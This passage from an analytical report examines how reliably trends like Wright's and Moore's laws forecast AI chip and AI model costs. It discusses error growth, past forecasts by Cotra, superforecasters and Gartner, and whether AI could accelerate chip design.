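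Errors grew at a similar pace under all the remaining rules. The typical forecast was off by roughly 25% after five years, 50% after ten and a factor of nearly three after twenty. These averages include products such as beer and aluminum, whose costs change slowly, so errors for AI chips are probably larger.

Wright's law has a small lead partly because it was tested using the true future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Lafond and colleagues also used true future output when they compared the two laws on 51 technologies. They found that when one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too.

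The laws agree because output tends to grow exponentially. Suppose the logarithm of cost changes by μ a year and the logarithm of cumulative output grows by g a year. Eliminating time from the two trends gives Wright's law with the exponent

ω = μ ÷ g

Nagy and colleagues measured all three numbers separately and found that this relation held closely for most technologies. Cumulative output also grows smoothly when yearly sales fluctuate, because one unusual year changes a long-run total only slightly.

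### When the two laws would disagree

For AI chips, μ is about −0.40 and g is about 0.92, since sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. Wright's exponent is therefore about −0.44, which means that cost falls 26% with each doubling of output. Lafond and colleagues found steeper declines for older chips, at 45% per doubling for transistors and 38% for DRAM. If Wright's law holds, the cost of AI chips has fallen quickly because output has grown so fast, and the decline would slow sharply if sales growth did.

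The table applies both laws to three paths for sales over the next five years. It assumes sales have grown 2.5-fold a year until now, so cumulative sales start at 1.67 times the latest year's sales.

| Yearly growth in computing power sold | Gain per dollar, Moore's law | Gain per dollar, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7.3-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 7.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| None | 7.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

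If sales stopped growing, Wright's law would predict a 23% gain in performance per dollar in the first year and only 7% in the fifth. This is an extreme case, because even with flat budgets, buyers would get more computing power each year as long as chips improved.

The historical tests do little to help choose between these forecasts, because output rarely fell much in the data Nagy and colleagues collected. Lafond and colleagues also point out that lower prices can increase sales, so a link between output and cost does not prove that output lowers the cost. If technical progress mainly drives sales, rather than the reverse, a slump in sales would slow the fall in costs less than Wright's law predicts.

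### How quickly forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The shocks average zero, have a standard deviation of σ, and have lasting effects. If Nvidia raises its prices by 15%, the random walk model starts all later forecasts from the higher price, whereas a fitted trend line would predict a return to the trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

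To forecast τ years ahead, an analyst estimates the drift from m past yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data. The variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift, or yearly rate of change. A small mistake in that rate adds to the error every year, so this term grows with the square of the horizon. It exceeds the first term once the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record.

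Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each made from only six years of data. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

Farmer and Lafond made the test more favorable to extrapolation by dropping 13 of their original 66 technologies because these showed no significant improvement over their whole record. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting early in a technology's life can't know whether it will improve.

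The model also assumes that very large shocks are extremely rare, but a shortage can move the price of a chip much further than a model based on ordinary years allows. Memory prices in 2026 are an example. In the data that Farmer and Lafond used, the price of DRAM fell about 36% a year, with a σ of 0.38. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the price per bit rose to roughly 4 to 4.5 times its earlier level. That is about five standard deviations above the old trend, and under the model the chance of such a rise is less than one in 100,000.

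### Five-year projections from three years of data

Epoch AI's series on AI chips runs from early 2023 to late 2025, or just under three yearly changes, which is too short to estimate σ. Estimating σ from the same data as the drift multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. This factor is infinite when m is 3. σ therefore has to come from another technology, and the long record for transistors gives 0.24.

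With that σ, a one-standard-deviation error multiplies or divides the forecast by these factors:

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 37 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A short record hardly affects the error of a one-year forecast but doubles the error factor of a ten-year one. The nine-year comparison of two Nvidia chips gives the same 49% as the three-year series, which is some evidence that the estimate of the drift is sound.

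At 49% a year, performance per dollar grows 7.3-fold in five years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly rate, 36% to 66%, gives a range of 4.7 to 12.6. The table compares these rates with the fall in the cost of a fixed AI result, which Gundlach and colleagues put at five- to tenfold a year:

| Yearly gain per dollar | Gain after five years | Future cost of what costs $1 million today |
|---|---|---|
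| 1.36-fold (chips, low) | 4.7-fold | $215,000 |
| 1.49-fold (chips, central) | 7.3-fold | $136,000 |
| 1.66-fold (chips, high) | 12.6-fold | $79,000 |
| 5-fold (AI results, low) | 3,125-fold | $320 |
| 10-fold (AI results, high) | 100,000-fold | $10 |

The range for chips is too narrow to use as a forecast, because it covers only uncertainty about the slope between 2023 and 2025 and holds only if that slope continues. With shocks as large as those for transistors, the formula gives a 90% range of about 1.7-fold to 31-fold over five years. Performance per dollar would grow by little more than 10% a year at the low end and nearly double every year at the high end. Even the high end is less than a thousandth of the 100,000-fold gain that a tenfold yearly rate implies.

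Forecasts of AI prices are far less certain. Prices for models at GPT-4's level go back only to March 2023. DNA sequencing has the fastest-falling cost in Farmer and Lafond's data, which fell 57% a year with a σ of 0.83. If AI prices are equally erratic, a five-year forecast based on three yearly changes is typically off by a factor of about 20. A forecast 100,000-fold fall in price could then be anything from 5,000-fold to 2 million-fold.

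Researchers also disagree on how fast costs fall. MIRI's estimate of how fast less advanced developers catch up corresponds to a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in cost. Published rates range from 5-fold to 26-fold a year, a gap that grows to a factor of 3,800 over five years. The highest rates probably overstate progress, since newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests. The cost of reaching a given score also falls more slowly as the score ages. Roodman and Bye found a 4.7-fold yearly fall for two-year-old scores, which would total about 2,300-fold over five years.

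A cost curve also needs a unit that measures the same thing over time. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1980 as in 2020, but an operation on a chip is worth more to its user if memory and connections improve too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced an index that compares chips for running AI models by their memory and connections as well as their speed. Switching to such an index would change the slope of the cost curve for the same chips.

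### How past forecasts turned out

An accurate forecast of the price of computing can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected how much computing power would be available in 2010 and predicted human-level AI by then. According to a wiki page on Moore's law, computers reached the projected power in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Moravec had compared the power of computers with that of a brain and left out the far larger amount of computation needed to train a model.

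In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford enough computation to train an AI that would transform the economy. To do this, she forecast that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so performance per dollar would grow 32% a year. She called her hardware forecasts the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates.

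In 2022, Cotra lowered her starting price of computation for three reasons. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rent she had assumed, and developers were achieving about half of peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections multiply the operations per dollar by between 6 and 13.5, so by her own later judgment, her first price was far too high.

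Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the revised figures with those of about 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, who took part in a tournament in 2022:

| Forecast | Operations per dollar | Later yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 32% |
| Superforecasters, for 2024 | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ | 18% |

The two groups answered slightly different questions. Tournament participants estimated a chip's retail price at its release, while Cotra allowed for large buyers' discounts.

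A 2023 follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, already above both forecasts. That estimate is generous, because an H100 would match it only by running at its full 16-bit speed for four years with no costs besides its $30,000 purchase price.

Actual prices give a more mixed result. An H100 rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and running at half its peak speed delivered about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, roughly a quarter of Cotra's figure. SemiAnalysis estimates that large cloud companies pay $2.31 an hour for a GB300. At that price, a chip with the B300's 8-bit speed delivers 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, or half that on 16-bit numbers. Cotra's figure was therefore nearly right for the owner with the lowest costs using 8-bit numbers, but too optimistic for an ordinary renter. The superforecasters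 were too pessimistic in every case, though only slightly for the renter.

Cotra and the superforecasters have both underestimated the rate of improvement so far. Over five years, Cotra's rate gives a fourfold gain and the superforecasters' rate gives a 2.3-fold gain, while the recent rate gives a 7.3-fold gain. But Cotra's figure was an average for 2025 to 2100, so a few fast years do not refute it.

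Her forecast of software progress was much further off. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, reports that she expected training methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual rate was about threefold. Over five years, her rate gives about a 4-fold gain, compared with 243-fold at the actual rate. The error is even larger if Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold a year is right.

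Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a task that no model had yet done. But according to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones. The image classifier record was a poor guide despite its length, because it covered a different task.

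### Gartner's forecast for 2030

In March 2026, Gartner predicted that running a language model with a trillion parameters would cost AI providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years is a tenfold reduction, or about 1.6-fold a year, which is slower than the optimists expect.

If chips' performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, as it has since 2023, the cost of the same computation will fall 86% in five years. Other savings would then need to reduce the cost by only another factor of 1.36 to reach Gartner's 90%. Yet Gartner lists many such savings, including better model designs, busier chips, processors built specially for running models, and moving some work to users' devices. Either Gartner expects chips to improve more slowly than they have since 2023, or the true fall will be well over 90%.

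Gartner's forecast is modest partly because it holds the model's size fixed instead of its ability. Much of the past fall in AI prices came from small models matching the scores of large ones, which Gartner's measure excludes. If a smaller model can do a customer's task in 2030, that customer should save far more than 90%.

Gartner's figures also imply a slowdown. Gartner expects models in 2030 to be up to 100 times as cost-efficient as the first models of similar size in 2022. If a tenfold gain comes after 2025, the other tenfold gain came in the three years before, at about 2.2-fold a year. Gartner's cost estimates are also considerably higher for a mix of old and new chips, which many providers will own, than for the newest chips alone.

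Expert forecasts deserve as much caution as trend lines. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

### Whether AI could speed up chip progress

All these forecasts assume that people keep improving chips at roughly the pace they always have. AI could change that pace by helping engineers arrange circuits, check designs and write the chips' software. Altman goes further and describes robots that build the chip plants.

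Cheaper design work would make little difference to prices. Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, are only 8% of its revenue, so even if research were free, buyers would save less than a tenth. Any large gain has to come from better designs, or from the same improvements arriving sooner.

A new chip design doesn't need a new factory if it suits an existing production line. TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, so the design can reach customers within months of being completed and tested.

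Suppose better design accounts for half of the recent improvement in chips, measured in logarithms, and new manufacturing processes and better memory account for the rest. If AI doubled the pace of design improvement and changed nothing else, performance per dollar would grow 82% a year instead of 49%. Over five years, it would grow 20-fold instead of 7.3-fold. Design alone would contribute a factor of 7.3, close to the roughly tenfold limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for removing waste from the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. A boost of this size could therefore last about five years before designers ran short of waste to remove, unless they found a different kind of improvement.

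Factories respond much more slowly, as the memory shortage has shown. A year after DRAM prices began rising sharply, Chinese manufacturers still needed up to two more years to complete most of their planned capacity, and suppliers expected tight supply into 2028. The memory in a B200 costs far more than the dies that a better design would improve. A faster processor also needs more data from memory, so better designs could make the shortage worse.

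Advanced packaging expanded faster, with TSMC raising its capacity almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. Two years is still a large part of a five-year forecast, and AI can shorten that time only where planning or engineering causes the delay. It does less to speed up plant construction or machine delivery.

The rising cost of chip factories also limits how far anyone can extend the curve. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that a forecaster who extends Moore's law should also extend Rock's law, the observation that these factories keep getting more expensive. One estimate cited there is 13% a year. To keep factory spending at a steady share of the economy, the industry would have to slow down about sixfold. If progress depends on new factories, a 3.5-year doubling time for operations per dollar would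 then lengthen to about 20 years.

This objection matters more for long forecasts than for short ones. If the cost of a factory rises 13% a year while the economy grows 3%, that cost as a share of the economy rises 1.6-fold in five years, an increase that AI companies' spending could cover. Over twenty years it rises more than sixfold. Robots that made factories cheaper to build would weaken the objection, but someone would first have to build the robots and the plants that make their chips.
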